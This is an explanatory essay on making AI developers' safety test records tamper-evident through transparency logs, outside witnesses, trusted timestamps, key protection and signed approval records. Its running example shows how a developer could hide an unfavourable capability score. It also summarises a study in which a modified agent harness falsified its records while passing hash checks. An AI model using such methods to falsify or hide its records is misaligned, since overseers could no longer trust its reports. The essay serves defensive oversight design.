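Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an authority that avoids the logs cannot issue certificates that work in them. So far, no customer or regulator rejects an AI model because its test records are missing from a public log. A hospital could make logging a condition of its contracts, and a cloud company could refuse to host unlogged models. But rejection has to be practical for whoever does it. A customer that has built its products around one model may need months to switch, whereas a website can replace its certificate in minutes. Even Google, which controls a dominant browser, took 21 months after Ayer's discovery to remove Symantec from the browser's trusted authorities.

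The contents of the logs are also public. During the system's design, some people proposed hiding domain names, but Google rejected this because dishonest authorities could use the same feature to hide false certificates. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy, and they could publish only a commitment to each record. However, a stranger could not search commitments for suspicious words the way Ayer searched the certificate logs, so only people with permission to open the entries could find anything wrong in them.

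Domain owners have a reason to check the logs, and they know which certificates should be there. Google knows which certificates it requested, so any other certificate for google.com is suspicious. An outsider who sees 2,000 commitments from an AI developer doesn't know which test runs should be in the log, but the staff who ran the tests and any outside testers do. If the log gave them a signed receipt for each run, the employee who saw the 23% score could later check whether that run was still there. The employee might be fired for reporting that it was missing, whereas Google took no such risk in reporting Symantec.

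Finally, there are several logs under different operators, so browsers can drop one without losing the record. If an AI developer keeps the only log of its own tests and that log fails a consistency check, there is no second copy to consult. Having several operators would be the easiest condition to meet, because commitments are so small that a developer could send every one to several outside organisations.

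### The case for copying it, and the main objection

Laurie and colleagues noted that their mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as it had a rule for which entries to accept. A log for AI could accept a hash of each released model's weights, a hash of its evaluation report and a signed approval, without anyone having to reveal a transcript. Buyers could check that they were getting the approved model, and a developer could not secretly replace a report after an accident. An auditor could see the documents behind the entries under a confidentiality agreement.

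Browsers at first accepted unlogged certificates. Chrome's first penalty, in 2015, was only the loss of a special status for one type of certificate, and general enforcement came five years after the original design. An AI log could also start with a mild penalty for not logging, such as loss of a government's preferred-supplier status. Later, buyers might require the approval itself to include proof of logging. Google (2026) is moving certificates in this direction with a new format that replaces the usual chain of signatures with a compact Merkle tree proof.

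The main objection is that a false certificate is useful to an attacker only if a victim's browser accepts it. The browser accepts it only with proof of logging, so the attacker has to log it. A developer, by contrast, benefits from keeping an unfavourable test result hidden. In the example, the buyer needs to see the approval and the 17% run. Nobody needs to accept the 23% run, so a buyer's refusal to use unlogged records would not force the developer to log it. The certificates for 1.1.1.1 show the same weakness on a small scale, since most of the software that could have accepted them did not check the logs.

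This objection is convincing for evaluation runs, but it does not apply to released models and their approvals, which developers have to present to someone. A public log like the one used for certificates could therefore keep a tamper-evident record of what a company released and what it said about the release at the time. It could not show that the company had disclosed all its tests.

Requiring developers to log every test run when it starts would help only if something stopped them from running the test privately first. Outside testers could make the rule partly effective, because they would know about the runs they carried out themselves.

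### Similar logs for software and AI services

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. A developer signs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for minutes. The developer's computer signs the release, and a public append-only log stores the signature with the release's hash and the signer's identity. Users can check their downloads against the log, and developers can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name. The Open Source Security Foundation has published software that uses Sigstore to sign AI model files, so the method already works for weight hashes. An entry records who signed which files and when, but not how the model performed in tests.

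By default, the Go programming language's tools will not install a public software package if its hash differs from the one in Google's public log.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the closest equivalent in a commercial AI service. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes hashes of each version of the server software in an append-only log and releases the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the phone checks signed statements from the servers about the software they are running, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. This is close to the browser's rule, and outside researchers can inspect enough of the software to find faults. But Apple operates the log and the servers, and writes the phone software that does the checking.

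*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft publishes a policy for its confidential AI service on Azure that specifies the approved versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt. The paper proposes a system for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications and want to keep the model and scoring rules secret. For each application, the system would produce a signed record containing the result and hashes of the document, the model and the rules. Applicants know what they submitted and have a reason to demand a check. The record could show an appeals board that the agency used the declared model on the right document, but not that the score was fair.

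## Signing keys, outside witnesses and trusted timestamps

An AI developer could copy the design of the certificate logs and still cheat if it runs the only log, because it would hold both the only copy of the records and the secret key that signs the tree heads. Anyone with both can replace the whole log, and no check that relies on the log alone will expose the change.

### Rewriting the log with the real key

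In the earlier example, the auditor had kept an old head and so noticed the deletion of the 23% run. If the developer had never shared its tree heads, an employee could delete entry 1,412, rebuild the tree, and use the real key to sign new heads for every past Friday with the old dates. A consistency proof between any two of the new heads would then succeed.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records an AI system's policy decisions. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside observer, the operator can keep two histories, go back to an older valid copy, or leave out records that no signed head covers yet.

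The rewrite still fails if an outside party, such as a regulator, kept the original log's head at 1,500 entries, because no consistency proof links that head to the altered log.

The developer could still evade accountability in several ways. It could have shown the regulator a different log from the beginning. It could also backdate new documents, or claim that a thief stole its signing key and forged the log head the regulator holds.

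| Problem | What the developer could do in the example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting history | Delete entry 1,412 and rebuild the tree | Outsiders keep old heads and ask for consistency proofs |
| Split view | Show the auditor a log with the 23% run and the regulator a log without it | Several witnesses countersign each head, or readers compare heads |
| Backdating | Raise the threshold to 25% after the run and date the change a month earlier | Timestamps from an outside party |
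| Lost or misused key | Disown an approval by saying that someone stole the key | Key hardware, shared keys, keys that change, timestamps on signatures |

### How a witness countersigns a tree head

A witness is an outside party that checks each new tree head against the last one it saw and then adds its own signature. Google and other operators follow a common specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, which works like this:

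1. The developer sends the witness its new head, the size of the last head that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the developer's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
3. The witness checks the proof. If the two heads have the same number of entries, their hashes must be identical.
4. The witness saves the new head and returns its signature with the current time.

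A witness's countersignature means that, at the stated time, this was the longest version of the log the witness had seen, and that it contained all the earlier entries unchanged. The witness has to compare the new head with its saved one and save the new one in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave the older head saved, and the developer could then replace the entries between the older head and the newer one.

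If the developer deletes entry 1,412 after a witness has signed the head for 1,500 entries, the witness will refuse the next head. The witness may also keep the failed request as evidence against the developer, whose signature it carries. An honest developer that had restored an old backup would get the same refusal and have to start a new log.

A dishonest developer could also open a new log under a different name. Witnesses recognise a log by its name, so the new log would start with a clean history. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance which log counts. *CLL* (2026), a draft standard for logs whose operator also writes the entries, identifies each log by both its producer and a log identifier.

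The witness does not need the transcripts, because it checks only whether the hashes fit together. Each request contains the log's name, the number of entries, the top hash, the signatures and at most 63 other hashes. For a log of 2,000 runs, the request is about a kilobyte. The witness does learn how fast the log is growing.

This also limits what a witness can vouch for. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the witness of a log for firmware (the software built into devices) could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Likewise, a witness to an AI developer's log could not tell whether a score was 23% or 17%. But it would need no confidentiality agreement and no clearance to read about biological weapons, and it could serve many unrelated logs.

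### Split views and how many witnesses must collude

A single witness can show that the log it saw never lost an entry, but a developer could show different versions of its log to different witnesses. To prevent this, readers can agree on a list of N witnesses and accept only heads that at least q of them have signed.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads. Any two groups of q witnesses out of N have at least 2q − N members in common, so the developer needs at least that many dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting heads accepted.

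| Witnesses (N) | Signatures required (q) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring every witness to sign would give the most protection, but any one witness could then stop the log by refusing to sign or going offline.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) showed that witness cosigning scales. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 of them acting together could not create a split view. The prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and merged them into one signature of about 100 bytes. An AI developer would need only a handful of witnesses and could attach their signatures separately.

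Readers can also compare heads with each other, which engineers call gossip. If two heads have the same size, their hashes must match. If the sizes differ, the readers ask the developer for a consistency proof. If the developer cannot supply one, the two signed heads prove that it kept two logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much the outside copy matters by forking a log at ten points. Checks on the log alone caught none of the forks, while comparison with hashes already published elsewhere caught all ten.

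Gossip suits AI safety records well because the few readers could email each other the latest log heads every week and compare them. The developer might object that its contracts make the heads confidential, so the contracts would need an exception for them. Sigsum, a project that runs public logs for signatures, treats witnessing as a proactive form of gossip because the comparison happens before anyone relies on the head.

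Neither method guarantees that a reader gets the latest head. A developer could show the auditor last month's head, which is genuine but does not cover the 23% run. The draft witness protocol does not yet settle how monitors will get fresh heads. An auditor's simplest defence is to reject any head whose countersignatures are more than, say, a week old.

### What a timestamp proves

Suppose the developer raises its threshold from 20% to 25% after the run and backdates the new text by a month. The head of safety's signature on it is valid, and the date comes from the company's own computer. An outside timestamp authority can supply a date that the company does not control.

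*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), published as RFC 3161, sets out the standard method for trusted timestamping. The developer sends a timestamping authority a hash of the document and, preferably, a random number. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs all of this, and returns it as a timestamp token. The developer checks the token and stores it with the document. The standard forbids the authority from examining the hash beyond checking its type and length, and from naming the requester in the token.

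The timestamp token proves that the document existed by the stated time. If a regulator applies a threshold only from the date of its timestamp, the developer cannot backdate a change to it.

The timestamp token does not show when an event happened. A transcript timestamped on Friday could come from a run on Tuesday or in March. The token also does not show that the transcript is true, because the authority will stamp an invented one too.

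A developer can also show that a record is no older than a certain date by including a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as one of the signed random numbers that NIST publishes at regular intervals. Staff could still copy an old score into a new record, so the two limits together date only the record, not the score.

Timestamping documents separately also lets someone prepare conflicting versions and later show only the convenient one. Peter Todd, who created the free timestamping service OpenTimestamps, gives the example of a dispute over what a colleague said in a chat. Someone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two versions of the chat. A developer could likewise timestamp one document with a 20% threshold and another with a 25% threshold. Timestamping the log's tree heads is better because both versions would then be entries in one log, and an auditor who opened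 those entries would find them.

Anyone who steals the authority's key can make tokens with any date, so nobody can trust even the old tokens signed with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, and say that an authority's own list of issued tokens may help to tell real ones from forgeries. They also advise timestamping old tokens again, because every key has a limited life.

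A public ledger removes the need to trust one authority. OpenTimestamps combines any number of hashes into a Merkle tree and puts the top hash into one transaction on Bitcoin, whose records are public and very hard to rewrite. Todd estimates that a Bitcoin block's timestamp is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. Confirmation takes a few hours, though a server returns a provisional proof in about a second. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes a standard based on this method, so that anyone with the Bitcoin data can check a date without contacting the service that made the proof.

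At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing one hash costs about $6.90 on Ethereum's main network and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing a head every hour for three months would cost about $15,000 on the main network and $5 on the cheaper one. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that, of the methods they compared, only a public ledger works when the parties have not agreed in advance whom to trust. But a developer and its regulator can easily agree on a witness or a timestamp authority, so for them a ledger is mainly a backup in case the authority closes or loses its key.

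### Protecting the signing key

Timestamps also make it harder for a company to disown a signature. Suppose the head of safety signs an approval on 3 October and has the signature timestamped the same day. If the company reports the key stolen in November, the timestamp still shows that the signature was made before the report. Pinkas (2003) gives this as the main purpose of the rules he proposed in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*. Adams and colleagues add that a policy may allow signers some time to report a theft, and that a signature is not final until that period ends. A regulator would want the period to be days rather than months.

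A hardware security module signs data without releasing the secret key. It stops a thief from copying the key, so a company's claim that a copy leaked is less believable. But the company owns the device and can have it sign any tree head, including one for a rewritten log.

A company can split its signing key so that it cannot sign alone. With a threshold signature, several people each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. If two executives and three outsiders hold shares and any three can sign, the executives need at least one outsider. The outsiders could also block a legitimate approval by refusing to sign. According to Syta and colleagues, such schemes typically have 3 to 10 holders, and one method they tested became very slow beyond about 16. The result usually looks like one ordinary signature and does not show who took part, so separate signatures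 are better when an auditor needs names.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed in 1997 that a computer should keep replacing the key that protects its log, so that a later theft cannot affect earlier entries. A simple version uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that only someone with the key can compute:

Tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Xᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the entry, Kᵢ is the current key and Tᵢ is the check value. The computer stores Tᵢ with the entry, computes the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the current one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,500 finds only the key for entry 1,501, and can use it to forge later entries but not to compute the key for entry 1,412, because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards. A trusted person who kept the first key can recompute all the others and check the whole log.

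Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method that requires little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a variant that keeps a long key in a hardware security module and uses a fresh part of it for each record. This variant can authenticate every record from the time the computer starts until the intruder takes full control. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) uses a single combined check value for the whole list of entries, and an intruder who has this value still cannot construct a different list that matches it.

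These methods protect an honest developer's log from intruders, but they do little against a dishonest developer, which can secretly keep the first key, compute every later key and rewrite the log from the start. Unless hardware forces the developer to erase its keys, outsiders have to trust that it did. Witnesses do not need that trust, because they keep their own copies of the log heads.

### Who should be the witnesses

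Syta and colleagues suggested that organisations in the same business could witness each other. For example, certificate authorities could countersign one another's certificates, and a country's banks could witness a national digital currency. AI developers could do the same or use other witnesses.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical competence | What it could see besides hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
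| Regulator | Can impose penalties, and the developer is not its client; its government may want the developer to succeed | May have to hire specialists | Any record that the law lets it demand |
| Paid auditor | Depends on the developer for income | High | The records that its contract covers |
| AI safety institute | Has public funding, but may need the developer's goodwill to get access to models | High | Transcripts of its own tests |
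| Rival developer | Gains from exposing a competitor, but may go easy on it in return for the same treatment | High | Nothing |
| Non-profit | Depends on donors and may run out of money | Varies; some already run public logs | Nothing |

A witness's independence and reliability matter more than its competence, because standard software does the checking. A safety institute has the advantage of being able to ask for inclusion proofs of its own tests. The auditor is probably more useful as a reader of the log, keeping its own copy of each head and accepting only heads with enough countersignatures.

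A rival developer acting as a witness might refuse to sign out of spite. If four of five witnesses must sign, one refusal does not block the log, but two rivals could block it together. A reasonable group might therefore be a regulator, a safety institute in another country, one rival and two unrelated non-profits. A regulator and an institute under the same government should count as one witness, since one minister could pressure both.

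### Services that operate today

Timestamping is the most mature of these services. Software publishers routinely use RFC 3161 timestamps so that their signatures stay valid after a certificate expires. OpenTimestamps lists four free servers that run on donations. It hashes files on the user's own computer, so they are never uploaded.

Public witnesses are newer. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small open-source computers built only for witnessing. A single Google team is behind all of them, so transparency.dev counts them as one "reputational unit" and wants more independent organisations to join. In April 2026, Google also had development and staging witnesses on its own servers and was still preparing a production version. The network company IPng Networks runs a staging witness and a testing witness, and has promised to support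 the testing witness until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users have "decent odds of encountering bugs".

An AI developer could apply now to have this network witness its log, but the network is still a staging service, so release decisions should not yet depend on it. A private group of witnesses would be easy to set up, because the witness software is open source and each witness would receive only about 22 requests a day, even if the developer in the example sent a new log head after every run.

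## Turning experiment tracking into signed safety records

Witnesses can confirm that a log has not lost any entries, but they never see what the entries contain. An auditor who opens an entry needs to learn which weights the staff tested, how they tested them and what the results were. Developers already store most of this information, but it is spread across several unconnected systems, and staff can edit it.

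### What developers already store

Engineers use experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases (W&B) to compare training runs. The training program sends its settings and results to the tracker, which displays them in tables and charts. In the version of MLflow that Databricks documents, each run has a status, start and end times, settings, measurements, tags and the address of its output folder.

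Test results often go elsewhere. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log file for every test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes the file's contents, which include the test's version, the model's name, the installed software packages, the number of times Inspect ran each task, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For each task, the file also contains the whole conversation and the score, and shows if a fallback model answered in place of the intended one.

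The decision to release a model may be recorded in a project-management ticket or an email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was live, which prompts it used and who authorised it. That information is often scattered across experiment trackers, release software, configuration files and email threads. The trackers often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

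Inspect's log identifies the model only by name and has no field for a weight hash or a release approval. A developer could put a weight hash in the log's free-form metadata, but nothing requires it.

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a record for medical AI that covers only the final selected model, because keeping data on every training run would take too much storage. A log of safety tests has to keep the rejected runs too, but it needs little storage, since 2,000 records of a kilobyte each come to two megabytes.

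More detail is lost before publication. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where outside testers and developers had both reported on the same thing, outside testers had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

### How staff can change these records

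According to W&B's *Delete runs*, users can select runs in a table and delete them. If they also delete the attached files, nobody can recover those files. After a run finishes, users can still edit its settings, name, tags and notes, or resume it and update its values. MLflow has a command that marks a run for deletion, and its users can change or delete tags after a run ends. These features suit research, where people make typos and abandon hundreds of failed experiments.

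Inspect keeps better track of changes. Its *inspect log* commands let staff exclude a task from a finished test, such as a broken one. Inspect then recalculates the result and rewrites the file, keeping the earlier score and recording who made the change and why. If someone excludes seven of the 23 tasks that the model solved in entry 1,412, the result becomes 16 out of 93, or 17.2%.

A reader of the unaltered file would see the seven exclusions, but anyone who can write to the file can also remove the history with a short script. The author's name comes from the user's Git settings or account name unless the user types another. UK AISI's *Log Files* warns people who receive logs from others that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, also currently produces unsigned reports that anyone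 handling them could edit, though its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

A developer can keep these tools and still get a tamper-evident record. When a test ends, the testing software hashes the log file and adds the hash to an append-only log. If someone later excludes seven tasks, the software adds an entry with the new hash, the reason for the change and the number of the original entry. An auditor can then compare both versions if the developer has kept the files.

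### A record for each test run

The table shows what the log could hold for the two runs in the example. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry 1,412 | Entry 1,655 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | 9c41… | 9c41… |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model), hash | a71f… | a71f… |
| Tools and scaffold | Command line, debugger, code search; scaffold hash 30be… | Command line only; scaffold hash d852… |
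| Test and version | Hacking test 3.2, 100 tasks, hash 77c0… | Hacking test 3.2, 100 tasks, hash 77c0… |
| Attempts per task | 5; one success is enough | 1 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; up to 2 million tokens per attempt | Temperature 1.0; up to 500,000 tokens per attempt |
| Transcript hash | e6d3… | 1b9a… |
| Score | 23% | 17% |
| Run by | Tester A, 1 September | Tester B, 14 September |
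| Earlier runs with the same weights and test | None | 1,412 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how long it can work on a task.

The two records have the same weight hash and the same test, so the scores are comparable in principle. They might differ because in the 17% run the model had fewer tools, a quarter of the tokens and one attempt per task. The number of attempts can matter a great deal. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

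The last field is the most useful to an auditor who opens only entry 1,655, because it points to the 23% run. The testing software should fill in this field by searching the log, since a tester might forget an earlier run or prefer not to mention it.

The software should also log the weight hash, the set-up and the test before the run begins, then add the transcript hash and score at the end. If a tester stops a run that is going badly, the log will hold a start without a result. (The entry numbers in the example count only results, so the starts could go in a separate log.)

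Because some fields are more sensitive than others, the developer can commit to each one separately, with its own random number, and then show an auditor the weight hash, test and score while keeping the system prompt hidden. Ten commitments take up 320 bytes.

### The approval record

Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers to be entries in their own right, linked to the technical evidence. In the example, the approval could contain:

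- the decision and its conditions: release checkpoint 41 without the stronger safeguards
- the weight hash and the hash of the rest of the system that customers will use
- the hash of the safety framework in force, with its 20% threshold
- the entries that the decision relies on: 1,655
- other runs of the same test on the same weights, with the reason for setting each one aside
- the approver's name, role, signature and the date.

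The head of safety also has to sign a list of the runs that were set aside. The original approval cited the 17% run and omitted the 23% run. Now the head of safety can list the 23% run, entry 1,412, and explain why it was set aside, for example because the testers had tuned its scaffold on the test's own tasks. An auditor can then examine that explanation. If the list is empty, a search of the log would show that the signed statement is false. This works only if the 23% run is in the log with the right weight hash.

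The framework's hash matters because a policy's wording can change while its name stays the same. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental format for recording AI systems' decisions as they run. The format lets a record name a policy without attaching the exact version, and Abak acknowledges that a checker may then be unable to reconstruct how the old rules would have applied.

Abak also keeps the decision, the instruction, the action and its observed effect in separate records, because evidence of one does not prove the next. For example, a signed approval for checkpoint 41 does not show that the company released the checkpoint. To establish that, the machines that serve customers have to record the hash of the checkpoint they are running, and a checker has to compare it with the approved hash.

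### Why a weight hash does not identify a deployed system

Those two hashes can differ even when the developer is honest, because developers often quantize a model (store its weights in a less precise format) to run it more cheaply, and that changes the hash. The developer therefore needs a signed conversion record that gives the hashes of the original and the copy and identifies the program that made the copy. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes having attested hardware produce such records, along with others that tie a test score to the model and the test data.

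*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a model must be hashed and signed again after every conversion. It proposes hashing on the same graphics processors that run the model, and arranging the weights in a Merkle tree so that a small change requires little new hashing. The tree saves no hashing when quantization changes every weight. A conversion record also cannot show that the converted model behaves like the original, so staff may have to repeat some tests.

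The weight hash stays the same when a developer changes the system prompt, tools or filters. One product name may also cover several models, with software that sends easy questions to a cheap model and risky questions to a more cautious one. A customer may then be using weights that the approval did not cover.

The approval should therefore refer to a manifest, a list of hashes covering the system prompt, the tools, the filters, the routing rules and every copy of the weights the service may use. Changing any item changes the manifest's hash. If every prompt change needed a new signature, approvers would soon sign without reading, so the framework would have to define which changes need new tests.

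### Software provenance and model signing

Software companies already have a method for linking such records. Someone who downloads a program usually cannot tell whether the publisher built it from the source code it claims to have used. With in-toto, an open framework for this problem, whoever carries out a step in making the software signs a statement listing the hashes of its input and output files. A checker confirms that the output of each step is the input of the next and that the right party signed each statement.

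SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far people can trust a statement about a build. At Build Level 1, the statement exists. At Level 2, the service that built the software signs the statement. At Level 3, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build instructions that its users write. An AI developer could apply the Level 3 rule to tests by having the testing service sign each record with a key that the testers cannot use. A tester could still choose a weak set-up, but could not sign a record with an invented score.

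The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that people who download a model from a public collection cannot tell whether it matches what its creators trained. They recommend signing during training and checking the signature at every later use. The foundation published the file format for these signatures in June. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, a signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The list can include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The format has room for other facts, and the working group planned to add training data sources and the hardware used.

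Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that this kind of signing covers stored files but not the answers a model gives. To cover test results too, a developer could publish each test record as an in-toto statement about the signed weights. *Atlas* (2025) goes further and proposes a signed chain covering data processing, training and later changes to the weights, with the statements kept in a public-style log.

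Such a chain follows the steps from training to release. Each step depends on the one before, so a missing statement is obvious. But no later step uses the output of the 23% run, so the chain would be complete without it. The approval record therefore needs to list the runs that were set aside.

Signatures also have to be checked. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators still have to check the signatures by hand when they load a model. Servers usually download the weights from a storage address and start answering requests without checking whether someone has replaced the files. Kliukovkin proposes an automatic check for KServe, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Hashing the weights as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them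 afterwards added up to 53%. The check cannot stop someone from altering the files on the server after they pass.

### What it costs to wait until an entry is stored

Suppose the testing software displays the 23% score a moment before it stores the entry. If the software crashed in that moment, or a tester saw the score and cut the power, the entry would be lost. To prevent this, the software has to confirm that the entry is on disk before it shows the score.

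Beshane measured how much the prototype slows down on an Apple M4 Pro computer when it waits for each entry to reach the disk. After each decision, the prototype returns a signed receipt that contains the entry's number and hash and shows whether the entry has reached permanent storage. It handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 142 microseconds when it did not wait, and about 242 a second with a median delay of 16 milliseconds when it did. Adding parallel workers did not help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order.

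This delay is trivial for safety tests. If each of the 2,000 runs has 500 logged actions, waiting for the disk takes about 70 minutes over the quarter, or two seconds per run. A service answering thousands of customers a second would need to store entries in batches or accept that a crash could lose the latest ones.

Beshane's figures cover one machine, and the receipt does not show that a second copy exists. But the receipt carries the developer's signature, so the tester who saw the 23% score could use it to prove that the entry once existed.

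### What AI developers have done

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with deadlines, and on 19 October 2026 it reported progress on linking outputs to the weights that produced them. It now signs all its internal token traffic. The signatures have caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as benign and extremely rare. This shows that the signatures work on real traffic, but one fault is too few to show how reliably they would catch a deliberate change.

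Anthropic has also built the prototype it had promised, which runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. A developer that used such a check during tests would not have to rely on a model name typed into a form. But Anthropic runs the check itself, so outsiders still have to trust the result.

Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. For the developer in the example, this might do more than token signing, because if the computers create the records automatically, the 23% run will be included whether or not the testers want it to be. But the published goal covers Anthropic's own monitoring and does not include outside witnesses or tree heads that an auditor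 could keep. Anthropic also intended to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support deeper access for independent evaluators, who could in principle read such records.

Google (2025) described model signing as a foundation and said it planned to cover datasets next, then build "fully tamper-proof metadata records" that people and machines can read. Google said the goal was to speed up the response when an attacker tampers with a model. Records of safety tests could use the same format, but Google did not mention them.

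### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a scheme that would give outsiders something to check. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, so each deployed version would carry a published hash in its name. The developer would run the tests for its system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, inside attested hardware that records complete transcripts. It would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow with a custodian, who would release it under conditions fixed in advance. One condition could be that public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks, so that releasing it adds little danger.

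Publishing the hash would take almost no effort and could begin now. At first it would only be a commitment, since customers cannot compute the hash. Tang also wants the model to give identical answers to repeated requests, so that checkers can replay old conversations. That takes extra engineering, because the same weights can produce slightly different results on different hardware.

The escrow is the most demanding part. A copy of the weights outside the company gives thieves a second target, and the check may come years after the release. But once the weights are public, anyone with the hacking test can run it with a strong scaffold and five attempts per task, which no log or signature makes possible. One run would prove little, given a standard deviation of four percentage points, but the average of twenty would show whether the model belonged above the 20% threshold, even if the developer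 had never logged the 23% run.

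## Why an authentic record can still be false

With the tools described so far, an auditor can confirm which key signed a test record and that nobody has changed it since. But the record may already have been wrong when someone wrote it.

### Five properties of a record

People who call a record "verified" may mean any of five things, and a record can have some of these properties without the others:

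- Integrity: the record has not changed since a certain moment.
- Authenticity: the holder of a certain key signed it.
- Order: it came before or after another entry, or existed by a certain date.
- Truth: what it describes really happened.
- Completeness: nothing that should be in the set of records is missing.

| Tool | Integrity | Authenticity | Order | Truth | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
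| Hash kept by an outsider | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, unless the signer signs a second version | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside timestamp | Yes | No | Shows that the record existed by a certain time | No | No |
| Append-only log with witnesses | Yes | Only if the author also signs the entry | Shows which entry joined the log first | No | Shows only that no logged entry has disappeared |

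Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out a general standard for logs of signed statements in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They warn that statements may not have entered a log in the order they were signed in, and that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning the signer. The same limit applies to digital diplomas and licences. In W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for such documents, "verifiable" does not imply that a credential's claims are true.

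### Why later calculations cannot add truth or completeness

A hash or a signature is computed from a file. If two different events would have left identical files, any check of the file gives the same result for both, so it cannot show which event took place.

Zhao (2026) uses this idea in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to prove a limit on completeness. In the running example, suppose the developer claims that no run of the hacking test on checkpoint 41 scored above 20%. In one history, the log contains every run and the highest score is 17%. In another, staff also ran the test on an unlogged computer and got 23%. The auditor sees the same log in both cases, so any fixed rule for judging it must give the same verdict. A verdict of "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the two histories, so the auditor can only answer that the log does not settle the question. Signatures, hash chains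 and witnesses do not help, because the missing run changes none of them.

An auditor can disprove the claim by finding one genuine 23% run in the log, whatever else is missing, but confirming it would require a second record that would have caught every run.

A hash chain can pass its check even if the record was false when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the software that runs a coding agent so that it wrote false records as it worked. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The software also kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, left some of the model's actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

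Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, pointed out that no security measure can protect log entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. A dishonest developer controls its machines from the first entry, so this limit applies to its entire log.

To check that a record is true and complete, an auditor needs another source, such as a second record that someone else made during the test. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record of the traffic between the agent's software and the model. In one set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the comparison, human readers voting in threes recognised only 37% of altered records and called 10% of the unaltered ones altered.

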